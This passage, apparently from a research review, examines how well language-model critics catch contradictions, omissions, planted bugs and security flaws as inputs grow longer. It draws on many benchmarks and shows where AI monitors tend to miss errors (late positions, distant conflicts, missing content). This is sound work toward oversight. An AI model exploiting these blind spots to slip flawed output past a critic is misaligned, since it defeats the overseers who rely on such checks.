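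In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B had to recite the information and the question word for word. It did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%. The recitation shows that the model could find the information when told to repeat it, but doesn't prove that it found the information when it answered wrongly.

Three controls tested what else about the long input could be responsible:

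- **Blank filler.** Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace, which contains nothing to distract the model. Llama and Mistral, the two open models, usually did better than with essays but still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens.
- **Information next to the question.** They moved the whitespace to the start, so that the distance between information and question stayed the same. Scores still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
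- **Hidden filler.** They kept the gap but blocked all attention to the filler. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's score on the programming problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, and Mistral's fell from 34.8% to 26.9%.

The last control, which hid the filler tokens, rules out dilution as the only cause, because hidden tokens get no attention weight. But it leaves a long distance between the information and the question, and position encodings can weaken attention over that distance. Moving the information next to the question removes the distance but leaves thousands of visible tokens competing for attention. No control removed both, so the effect attributed to "length alone" may come from competition in one experiment and distance in the other. Hiding the filler also hurt Llama more on programming than visible whitespace did, perhaps because it was never trained with such a gap.

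Commercial models' scores usually fell less. With whitespace between the information and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the arithmetic task at any length, and Gemini's score on school maths rose. A Claude Sonnet model was the exception, losing 67.6 points on general knowledge at 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on these three models, so they could still have lost points because they failed to find the information.

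Another experiment supports the idea that the models had trouble using what they found. Mistral first recited the relevant information, then solved the maths problem from that recitation in a new, short input. This raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original input contained 26,250 tokens of essays.

Veseli and colleagues found that position mattered much less once a model had retrieved the stated fact. The two studies are consistent if position mainly affects whether a model finds a passage, while length also affects how well it reasons about that passage.

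### What this predicts for a critic

None of these experiments asked a model to review a text for errors, so we can only infer what they imply for critics. A critic has no particular passage to match, so its margin d is probably small. In the simple case, a margin of 5 at 1,000 tokens gives a lower weight than a margin of 10 at 100,000 tokens. If real critics behave similarly, they will start to miss errors at lengths where the same model still answers specific questions about the text correctly. Researchers could test this by planting an error, adding more and more text, and measuring how much attention the flawed passage receives.

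The type of error should matter too. The model has enough information to recognise "February 30" as an error while it processes the date, although it still has to carry that information through to its answer. With the railway's growth figures, the words "passenger numbers" beside the table can help the model find the same words in the earlier sentence. The causal mask only allows attention from the later passage to the earlier one. Because of position encodings, the mismatch should become harder to catch as the two passages move apart, even if the total length stays the same.

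Explanations of position effects differ on where a model should miss the most errors. The causal mask and attention sinks favour early material, position encodings favour late material, and training could favour both ends. Only a preference for early material is consistent with models missing errors late in Sovrano and colleagues' code files, but it can't explain why similar models do well on late material in retrieval tests. The task must also matter. For example, a model may tend to stop after listing a few errors.

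*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) comes closer to a critic's situation because it tested rules that a coding agent must always follow, with no question pointing to them. It found no detectable effect of position across five positions in the file. The paper tentatively suggests that the U-shape depends on having a question to answer, but the data are also compatible with a small U-shape.

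The theories also explain little about false alarms. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) describes a task in which models copy a text while replacing certain words. Among GPT-4o mini's answers that kept the text's line structure but changed words that should have been left alone, 66% still contained every required replacement. Unnecessary changes can therefore occur without missed replacements, and a critic's false alarms may need a different explanation from its misses.

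Probes could test whether a critic detects errors that it doesn't report. Researchers could plant errors in documents and train a probe to locate them from the critic's hidden states. If the probe found errors that the critic didn't report, an overseer with access to those states could use the probe as an extra warning. If the probe missed them too, the critic probably never detected them, and prompting it to report more of what it detects wouldn't help.

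## Contradictions between distant passages and missing content

A critic can find a contradiction between passages only by comparing them, because each passage looks correct on its own. Models miss many of these contradictions even in documents of under a thousand words, and in one test they did much worse on longer stories. Studies so far don't show that the distance between the conflicting passages is the cause. Missing content is even harder to detect, because the document contains no wrong passage to find.

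### What a critic has to do

Suppose page 14 of the railway's annual report gives 3 March as the date the Northgate tunnel reopened. On page 171, a note on insurance gives 19 May as the date trains resumed under Carr Hill, where the tunnel runs. When the model processes page 171, it needs access to the date on page 14. It also has to recognise that both sentences concern the tunnel's reopening, compare the dates, and judge whether both can be true, as they could be if freight trains returned in March and passenger trains in May.

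The critic misses a contradiction if it fails at any of these four steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the critic would catch only about two thirds of contradictions.

Some models fail at the last step even when the input is short. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models sets of relations between fictional places that couldn't all be true. The models had to infer a relation between two places or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o noticed it in 15% of 380 cases, while o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, noticed it in 99%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five open models without such training never noticed contradictory premises, whether the contradiction came early or late, and mostly continued the chain of deductions. Reasoning models did better, but none reached 95%.

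When a critic model misses a contradiction in a long report, the length may not be the cause. An overseer can test this by giving the critic only the two conflicting sentences. If the critic still misses the contradiction, a shorter document wouldn't have helped.

### Why a critic need not compare every pair

A document with m claims contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs of claims, because each claim can pair with m − 1 others and multiplying m by m − 1 counts every pair twice. A document with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, and one with 2,000 claims has about 2 million.

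Most of these pairs can't conflict because they concern different subjects. If 2,000 claims divide evenly into 200 subjects, each subject has ten claims and 45 pairs, which leaves 9,000 pairs. Attention also compares each token with every earlier one in a single pass, although a high attention score only marks two tokens as related and doesn't show that they contradict each other.

Software can narrow the search in a similar way. *LegalWiz* (2025), a system for legal documents, first uses a fast search to select pairs of related statements. A smaller model then discards the pairs it confidently judges compatible, and GPT-4o decides whether the statements in each remaining pair can both be true. A filter can discard a real conflict when the two statements use different words, as in the tunnel example.

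In theory, a critic could need far fewer checks. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that checks whole groups of claims for consistency and then divides the inconsistent groups. The number of checks grows in proportion to k log m for a conflict between k of the m claims. For two conflicting claims among 2,000, k log m is about 22 with base-2 logarithms. But this assumes a perfect judge, and the early checks cover large parts of the document at once, which critics already do badly.

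Checking every pair of sentences separately can produce false alarms, because many pairs look contradictory only out of context. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tried this on short stories, using a small model trained to recognise contradictory sentences. The model was right 53% of the time about whether a story contained a contradiction, compared with 50% for guessing, and it almost never identified the right sentences. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs, so a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of them would report about 16 contradictions in a consistent story.

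Comparing statements in pairs also misses some contradictions. If a report gives passenger totals of 4, 3 and 2 million for a country's three regions and 10 million for the whole country, any two of the figures could be true together, but all four can't.

### Contradictions within one document

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) is an early test set for contradictions within a single document. It contains 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without one, taken from news, stories and Wikipedia and ranging from 100 to 2,200 tokens. GPT-4 wrote statements that contradicted the originals, software either inserted them or replaced the originals with them, and people checked the results.

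GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. It flagged 8% of the contradictory documents when it only had to answer yes or no, and 39% when it also had to quote evidence. The evidence was right in 93% of the latter cases. When told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most likely sentences, GPT-4 included the altered sentence 70% of the time, compared with 16% expected from random choice.

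The table breaks down the results of the five-sentence task. Each figure is the percentage of documents in which the model's five sentences included the altered one.

| Documents | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 tokens | 50 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| 500–1,000 tokens | 184 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| 1,000–1,500 tokens | 143 | 44.1 | 74.1 |
| 1,500–2,200 tokens | 72 | 41.7 | 68.1 |
| Conflict within one sentence | 73 | 37.0 | 50.7 |
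| Conflict up to four sentences apart | 220 | 38.6 | 63.2 |
| Conflict more than four sentences apart | 155 | 51.0 | 89.0 |

Neither model got steadily worse as documents grew. Random guessing becomes less accurate with length, since five random picks include the altered sentence a third of the time in a 15-sentence document but only 6% of the time in an 80-sentence one, so the models' advantage over guessing may have grown.

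Both models did best when the conflicting passages were far apart, which Li and colleagues hadn't expected. They suspect the type of contradiction explains this result. GPT-4 found 88% of numerical contradictions but only 50% of those about emotions, and the types weren't evenly spread across distances. An altered statement can also conflict with several other passages, which would make it easier to catch.

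GPT-4 did only a little better when it was given one of the two conflicting sentences and had to find the other. It succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 70% in the earlier task. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 could name five sentences in the earlier task.

In January 2026, Tan and colleagues used ContraDoc to study how well models identify the contradictory sentences. Their method, redact-and-retry, deletes the sentences the model reports and asks it again about the shortened document, until it finds nothing more. The model then rechecks the sentences it has collected and must keep at least one. They also built documents with two altered sentences each. Redact-and-retry was the best method overall for identifying the right sentences, with both GPT-4o and an open Llama model.

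Redact-and-retry has two weaknesses for an overseer. It stops if the model's first answer is that the document has no contradiction, so it can't recover any error in that document. Deleting a sentence can also hide a second error that conflicted only with that sentence. Tan and colleagues left the effect of document length to future work.

When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents, compared with GPT-4's 39%, but it also raised far more false alarms. GPT-4 flagged only about 5.5% of the clean documents, so its informedness was about 0.33, almost as high as GPT-4o's 0.36. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4o's higher recall came mainly from answering yes more often.

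### Plot holes in longer stories

Ahuja and colleagues created plot holes in stories by choosing a fact from the first act and rewriting the later acts as if it were false. A short set has 414 stories averaging 731 words, and a long set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words. About half the stories in each set have a plot hole. The models had to decide whether each story had one and, if so, identify a sentence from each side of the contradiction.

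The first two results columns in the table show how often the critic correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole. For the last two, the critic also had to identify the right sentences when the story was flawed.

| Critic | Verdict, short | Verdict, long | With sentences, short | With sentences, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
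| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Always answers "no error" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | not reported | 0.68 | not reported |

With equal numbers of flawed and clean stories, informedness is twice the verdict accuracy, minus one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's informedness therefore fell from 0.52, the same as the human readers', to about 0.12. On the long stories, only o1 and the older GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on both measures than a critic that never reports an error, and their leads on the stricter measure were tiny.

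More reasoning rarely helped. On the short stories, o3-mini's score for naming the right sentences fell from 0.52 at low effort to 0.47 at high effort, despite more than five times as much reasoning. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept pursuing it. Models also reported plot holes where there were none, for example when a character was bluffing or an animal talked in a fairy tale. People rarely made this mistake and more often overlooked a detail.

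Length may not explain the whole drop, because the long set contains only fairy tales, while the short set also includes myths, legends and historical fiction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can do better on longer material, as GPT-5 did in Lovering and colleagues' test.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models write stories and found that the number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length. The number of pairs of passages rises with the square of the length, so contradictory pairs make up a smaller share of all pairs in longer stories.

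### Separating distance from total length

Total length and the distance between two passages often rise together. In the plot-hole stories, the original fact is in the first act and the conflict comes later, so a story four times as long tends to have about four times as much text between them. The drop in scores could come from either the added length or the added distance.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, came closest to varying distance alone. They placed conflicting documents either near each other or far apart within a set and tested Claude 3 and Llama 3 models. Most models did as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 18.8 points higher with the documents far apart, but the gain was only 0.7 points when it reasoned step by step.

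| Study | Total length | Distance between passages | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDoc, grouped by length | Varies | Not controlled | No steady change |
| ContraDoc, grouped by distance | Not controlled | Varies | Better when far apart |
| Gokul and colleagues | Same set of documents | Varies | Same or better when far apart |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Varies | Grows with length | Worse in longer stories |

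Neither study of distance found the decline in detection that position encodings would suggest. However, ContraDoc's longest documents have only 2,200 tokens, so distance could still matter in a report of 100,000 tokens.

A better experiment would plant one contradiction and vary where the filler goes. Adding filler before or after both passages lengthens the document but keeps the distance between them fixed. Moving that filler between the passages then increases the distance while the length stays the same. The experiment would also need many examples. *LongBench Pro* (2026) includes a task on locating contradictory passages at six lengths, but the task has only ten samples per length, so one sample can shift the result by up to ten points.

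In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and found that review systems caught fewer of those further from a paper's main claims. They measured distance by counting links in a map of the paper's claims and evidence, so a "distant" detail may be in the sentence after a main claim. Their result therefore concerns a detail's importance rather than its position in the text, and a system that writes a general review may detect minor problems but leave them out.

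### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Wikipedia is too large for any model to read at once, so a critic has to search for passages that might conflict. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact, searches for related passages, uses what it finds to guide further searches, and gives the fact an inconsistency score. One conflict concerned François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere dated the title 23 years earlier, around the time of his birth.

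CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The estimated inconsistency rate is therefore at least 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points), since CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts.

Semnani and colleagues also built a test set of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact, CLAIRE gave the inconsistent one the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may be too high, because annotators relied on CLAIRE's own searches to label the facts. They might have labeled a fact "consistent" when CLAIRE could not find the contradiction.

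In early tests, people were good at judging whether two passages conflicted but slow to find the relevant pages. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. A search system like CLAIRE brings passages together, so the distance between them no longer matters, but it can't compare passages it fails to retrieve.

### Missing content leaves nothing to find

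A critic can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but it has no such passages to compare when content is missing. If the railway's report left out a serious accident, every sentence in it could still be true.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of the problem by giving models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The two copies together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

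The table gives F1 scores as percentages. For the last column, Fu and colleagues put a "missing line" marker in each gap.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 | not tested |
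| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The same three models that Fu and colleagues tested with markers did far better at finding added lines, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. But the added lines came from Harry Potter, so they would stand out in a poem or program even to a reader who hadn't seen the original.

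Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism causes the problem, because a deleted line has no tokens in the copy and so no keys for a query to match. The higher scores with markers fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where the gap is. A model can then find the line before the marker in the original and copy the next one, which is much like a needle test.

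The effect of length depended on the material. Across three models, length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, 19% on numbers and 8% on code changes. These results don't separate the effect of length from that of distance, because a longer document also puts more text between a line in the original and the gap in the copy.

Models scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think that scattered gaps interrupt a model more than long runs of missing lines do, but F1 also tends to fall simply because errors are sparser. When the original is available, an ordinary file-comparison program can solve the task.

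### Omissions without a second copy

Critics more often have to compare a document with a source that is worded differently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written medical notes, which a critic checks against a transcript of the consultation. They made 500 flawed notes by removing, adding or altering one fact in each, then tested eight versions of a GPT-based critic.

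The critics scored a flawed note lower than its correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. The critic version that flagged the most notes with omissions caught 42% of them, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

Rewording the request or combining several answers didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped more, because it gives the critic something specific to search for. One system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Informedness was 0.22 for the separate steps and 0.31 for the single prompt, up from about 0.10 for the version that flagged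 the most.

Both methods struggled when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact. The eight original critics answered without reasoning first, so stronger settings might have narrowed the gap. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they missed most of both.

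Models have similar trouble completing lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed sets of acceptable answers and recovered 10% to 15% of the missing ones. They also added about one wrong answer to each complete set. A stronger model suggested more additions, but its detection rate for omissions was statistically indistinguishable from its false alarm rate.

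Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose changing one fact in the source, such as a growth figure, and measuring how much the probability the model assigns to the existing summary falls, instead of asking the model for a verdict. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact, and little change suggests that it doesn't. But someone must choose the fact first, so the test is better at confirming suspected omissions than finding unexpected ones.

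The railway's report has no transcript or original from which to draw a list of facts. An overseer could instead list what an annual report should contain, such as accidents, debts and pending lawsuits, and ask the critic to find each item. The critic would still not notice a missing item that nobody had thought to list.

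## Bugs in long code files

Code is useful for testing error detection because researchers can plant a bug on a known line and check a model's answer automatically. Models find fewer bugs as code gets longer, but results differ on where in the code they miss the most. Models did worst on bugs near the middle in one experiment and near the end in three others, while a fifth experiment found no effect of position. The experiments also differed in the type of bug, the surrounding code and the answer models had to give.

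### Syntax errors in stacked Python code

Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024), in *Bug in the Code Stack*, adapted the needle test to code. They joined short, unrelated Python samples into stacks of 500 to 16,000 tokens, after an automatic checker had removed any samples with syntax errors. They then put one syntax error, such as a missing colon, into each stack, at the start, at the end or at one of three evenly spaced points in between. The model had to identify both the error's line number and its type, from a list of seven.

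The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five positions.

| Model | 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 84 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 | 74 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 72 | 46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84 | 50 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 47 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58 | 43 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54 | 29 | 6 |
| Codestral | 62 | 29 | 5 |
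| Llama 3 70B | 60 | 17 | not tested |
| Command-R+ | 42 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 37 | 3 | 2 |

The top four models scored almost the same at 500 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens their scores ranged from 18% to 74%. A test on short code would not have shown which of them was best at finding bugs in long code. Context window size didn't predict this either. Claude 3 Opus scored lower than GPT-4o despite having a larger window, and 16,000 tokens fill less than a tenth of that window.

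Detection also depended on the type of error. On average, the models found 65% of missing colons but only 26% of missing quotation marks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 96% and 5%. In some of these failures, the model may have noticed the error but labeled it wrongly, because a missing quotation mark is easy to confuse with a mismatched one, which was a separate type on the list.

Most models did best with errors near the top or bottom of the stack, and many did worse near the centre. This dip resembles the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found for facts, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the decline with length. Lee and colleagues describe the dip without giving average scores by position, and each model apparently had only five attempts at each combination of length and position. Even that number is uncertain, because five attempts at each of five positions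 would make 25 per length and every score would be a multiple of 4%, but many of the published scores are not.

Finding a piece of code from a description is much easier than finding a bug. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that a coding model with 8 billion parameters always found the described snippet in code of up to 32,000 tokens.

The bugs that reach users are in code that runs. A missing colon stops a Python program from running, and Python reports it, so finding one doesn't require a language model.

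### Security flaws in real files

Sovrano and colleagues took 794 flaws from a public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities. Developers had repaired each flaw by changing a single code file, so the researchers used the file from before the repair as the flawed version and the file from after it as the clean one. The flaws were of three types: path traversal, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a website's database, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two models from Mistral.

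The models were told which type of flaw to look for and asked to answer yes or no, explain briefly and give the flawed line. Recall on whole files ranged from 18% (the smaller Mistral model on cross-site scripting) to 60% (GPT-4 Turbo on path traversal).

The models also raised false alarms on most of the repaired files. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o reported path traversal in about 103 of the 105 files where developers had fixed it, and cross-site scripting in about 94% of the files repaired for that flaw. Some repaired files may contain other flaws of the same type, but these are unlikely to explain so many reports. Always answering "no" would have been right for about half of all files, while the best accuracy in the study was 32%.

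In the unaltered files, recall for all three types of flaw fell as file size and the amount of code before the flaw increased. The follow-up experiment moved the same flaws through padded files and gave the same result. It used about 530 files for each type of flaw, and every model reviewed each file five times. Position had a stronger effect than file size. In the largest files, the models found flaws mostly near the beginning, and their scores didn't recover near the end. Sovrano and colleagues call this pattern "lost in the end".

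The lines that models wrongly named were spread fairly evenly in files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters but clustered near the start in files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters. Most real flaws in the collection also lie early, so Sovrano and colleagues suspect that models learned from their training data to expect flaws early in a file and use position as a shortcut.

The answer format may also explain why models miss late flaws. The request allowed only one flawed line in the answer, and the models nearly always named one, even in repaired files. A model that names the first suspicious line it finds would miss a flaw near the end whenever an earlier line looked suspicious, even if it could have recognised the flaw. The experiment can't separate this from a failure to notice the flaw.

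Asking a model for every flaw might not be enough, because models tend to stop after a few. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested files with one to nine vulnerabilities each. In C programs, the open model Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the flaws when each file had one (an average of 0.7 per file) and 15% when each had nine (1.3 per file), with no false reports in either case. If a model lists flaws in the order it reads them, stopping early would also make it miss flaws near the end of the file.

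### What smaller chunks changed

Sovrano and colleagues then cut the 794 flawed files into chunks of at most 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters and gave the models one chunk at a time. They report an average relative gain in recall of more than 37%, using the chunk size that worked best for each model and type of flaw. Average recall rose from 38% to 51%, so the models still missed about half the flaws.

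The table averages the six models for each type.

| Type of flaw | Median file, characters | Recall, whole file | Recall, best chunk size | Best chunk size, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 8,654 | 23% | 37% | 500 for five models, 1,500 for one |
| SQL injection | 6,255 | 45% | 60% | 500 for three models, 1,500 for three |
| Path traversal | 7,534 | 47% | 56% | 500 to 6,500 |

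GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o detected path traversal vulnerabilities best when given the largest chunks, which suggests that they used the surrounding code. For cross-site scripting, the best chunk size was usually smaller than an average function.

These figures probably overstate how much chunking helps. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best chunk size on the same files they used to measure the gain, so recall on new files would tend to be lower. Chunking also gives the model more guesses, because it can name only one line in a whole file of 8,654 characters but up to 18 when the same file is split into chunks of 500 characters. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra guesses rather than from better reading of each chunk.

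Precision fell because there were many more chunks without a flaw. If only one of those 18 chunks contains the flaw and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, the file has a 58% chance of at least one false report. Sovrano and colleagues found that most false reports came from lost context. For example, all six models flagged a database query that used a visitor's input, because the code that made the input safe was in another chunk.

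### Faults in the first and last quarters of a program

Many bugs make a program give the wrong result without creating a security risk. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted simple bugs of this kind in 637 Python and 670 Java programs. They made a loop run one time too many or too few, swapped a plus for a minus, swapped "and" for "or", or made a function stop early. Ten models received a description of what the program should do, followed by the program, and had to name the faulty line.

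Of the faults that the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last. These percentages imply a ninefold difference in recall only if every quarter contained the same number of faults. Haroon and colleagues drew locations at random from the four quarters, but a swapped plus sign, for example, needs a line with a plus sign, and such lines may be more common in some quarters than in others. Their accuracy scores, which don't depend on how many faults each quarter contained, were also highest in the first quarter and lowest in the last for all four types of fault.

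The true decline could be steeper than the measured one. The researchers discarded every fault that none of the ten models found, because the description might be too vague to identify it. If all the models missed some late faults because of their position, the results exclude those faults too.

Haroon and colleagues also reordered the functions in Java programs where a model had already found the fault. Reordering doesn't affect what the program does, but accuracy on the same faults dropped by 83%. The drop may not be due to position, because other harmless edits lowered accuracy almost as much. Across all such edits, including new variable names, misleading comments and added code that never runs, the models failed to find the same fault again in 78% of cases. The models may simply be fragile, and some of these failures might have occurred even if the researchers had repeated the original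 request.

*Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a model favored early code in a related task. For each of 501 real bugs in Java projects, the model received a failing test, the error trace and a list of the methods (Java's name for functions) that ran during the test. It had to rank the ten most suspicious methods. GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty method first in 57% of cases when it was at the top of the list and in 19% when the list was reversed.

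A random order gave about 21% accuracy, hardly better than the reversed order. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from being at the very top of the list, with no steady decline in accuracy further down. Accuracy also fell with short inputs, from 79% to 44% in the shortest quarter of the requests, which listed six methods on average. An uncertain model may partly copy the order it was given, which would produce this result at any length.

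When Rafi and colleagues supplied the methods ten at a time and carried the ranking forward, the accuracy gap between the two orders was about one percentage point, compared with 22 points when they supplied 50 at a time. Average accuracy across the two orders was 43% with batches of ten and 45% with batches of 50, so the smaller batches made accuracy less dependent on order without raising it.

Within a single function, an error's position may hardly matter. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, whether functions in C, C++ and Java were vulnerable. They found no significant effect of the flaw's position, and F1 was slightly higher for longer functions. But average F1 was only 0.65 to 0.68, depending on the language, and if half the functions were flawed, a model that called every function vulnerable would score 0.67. Recall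 was between 79% and 91% for each category of flaw. A model that flags nearly every function could show no position effect even if it were bad at finding flaws near the end.

### Why the curves disagree

The table sets the five experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Error | Surrounding code | Answer | Position with most misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Broken syntax | Unrelated samples | One line and the error type | Near the middle |
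| Sovrano and colleagues | Security flaw | Same file or project | One line | Near the end |
| Haroon and colleagues | Wrong logic | Same program | One line | Last quarter |
| Rafi and colleagues | Real bug with a failing test | Methods run by the test | Ranked list of ten | End of the list |
| Wu, Li and colleagues | Security flaw | One function | Yes or no | No clear effect |

Length doesn't explain the disagreement. The largest files in the security experiment had about 6,000 tokens, and the programs with planted logic faults averaged about 4,000. Both are well within the range where Lee and colleagues saw the dip in the middle.

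Llama 3 and GPT-4o both missed flaws near the end of 25,000-character files, which take up most of Llama 3's context window but leave GPT-4o's almost empty. Veseli and colleagues found that models favour late material when the input nearly fills the window, so Llama 3 should have done well on these flaws. The share of the window that the input fills therefore doesn't explain the misses either.

Differences in model generation can't easily explain why the first two experiments got different results. Both ran in 2024 and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Model generation could explain the difference only if the dip in the middle came entirely from the seven other models that Lee and colleagues tested.

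The difference between syntax and meaning is a more likely explanation. A missing colon is a local error, but whether a database query is safe depends on what earlier code did to the visitor's input. In the experiment with logic faults, the faulty line contradicts the description at the top of the request, so a fault in the last quarter of the file is also further from that description. The failing test serves a similar purpose in the study by Rafi and colleagues. The apparent effect of position in the file could therefore partly be an effect of distance from the description or test. Researchers could check this by repeating the description after the code.

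The surrounding code also matters because it can contain lines that resemble the answer. Lee and colleagues had removed all other syntax errors, so their stack had no such lines. Code from a real web project has many lines that handle visitors' input and look risky. These act like the distractors in Chroma's needle tests, and more of them come before a flaw late in the file. This fits the early wrong guesses in the security experiment, especially since the models could name only one line.

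The experiments also placed the instruction differently. In the security and logic experiments, the whole request came before the code. Lee and colleagues put the task and two examples before the code, and the list of error types and the answer format after it. Having parts of the request on both sides could help a model find bugs at both ends of the stack. But no researcher has moved the instruction while keeping the code the same, and the request's position alone doesn't explain why models missed late flaws close to where they began to answer.

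A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers could plant a syntax error and a security flaw at the same places in the same files, surround them with related filler code in half the trials and unrelated filler in the rest, and ask the model for either one line or every suspicious line. If the model also missed syntax errors near the end of related code, the filler would be the main cause. If it found the late flaws it had missed once it could list every suspicious line, the one-answer limit would be the cause.

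### Filtering false alarms at Tencent

A critic can also fail by accepting a warning that is wrong. Many companies scan their code with static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the program and raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 warnings from such tools about Tencent's advertising software. Human reviewers had judged 105 to be real bugs and 328 to be false alarms, taking 10 to 20 minutes per warning.

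Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, had to tell real bugs from false alarms. With a basic prompt, they did little better than chance. GPT-4o kept 66% of the real bugs but also 55% of the false alarms, for an informedness of 0.11. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to find the conditions that must hold for the program to reach a suspected bug, then has the model check whether they can all hold together. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, for an informedness between 0.73 and 0.82.

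In the cases that every method got wrong, the function with the warning was on average 95.6 lines longer than in the whole set. Du, Feng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reason over long code. But these functions also contained 21 more conditional statements on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity. The study didn't measure the effect of error position.

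For this task, adding code relevant to the warning can help more than keeping the input short. The LLM4SA method gives the model hundreds of lines around the warning, including the functions that call the suspect code and those it calls. Its informedness was between 0.61 and 0.78, far above that of the basic request.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these position tests on models released in 2026. The newest model in the experiment with logic faults was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In that experiment, newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved on their predecessors' overall accuracy by only 1% to 2%, which doesn't show whether late faults became easier to find.

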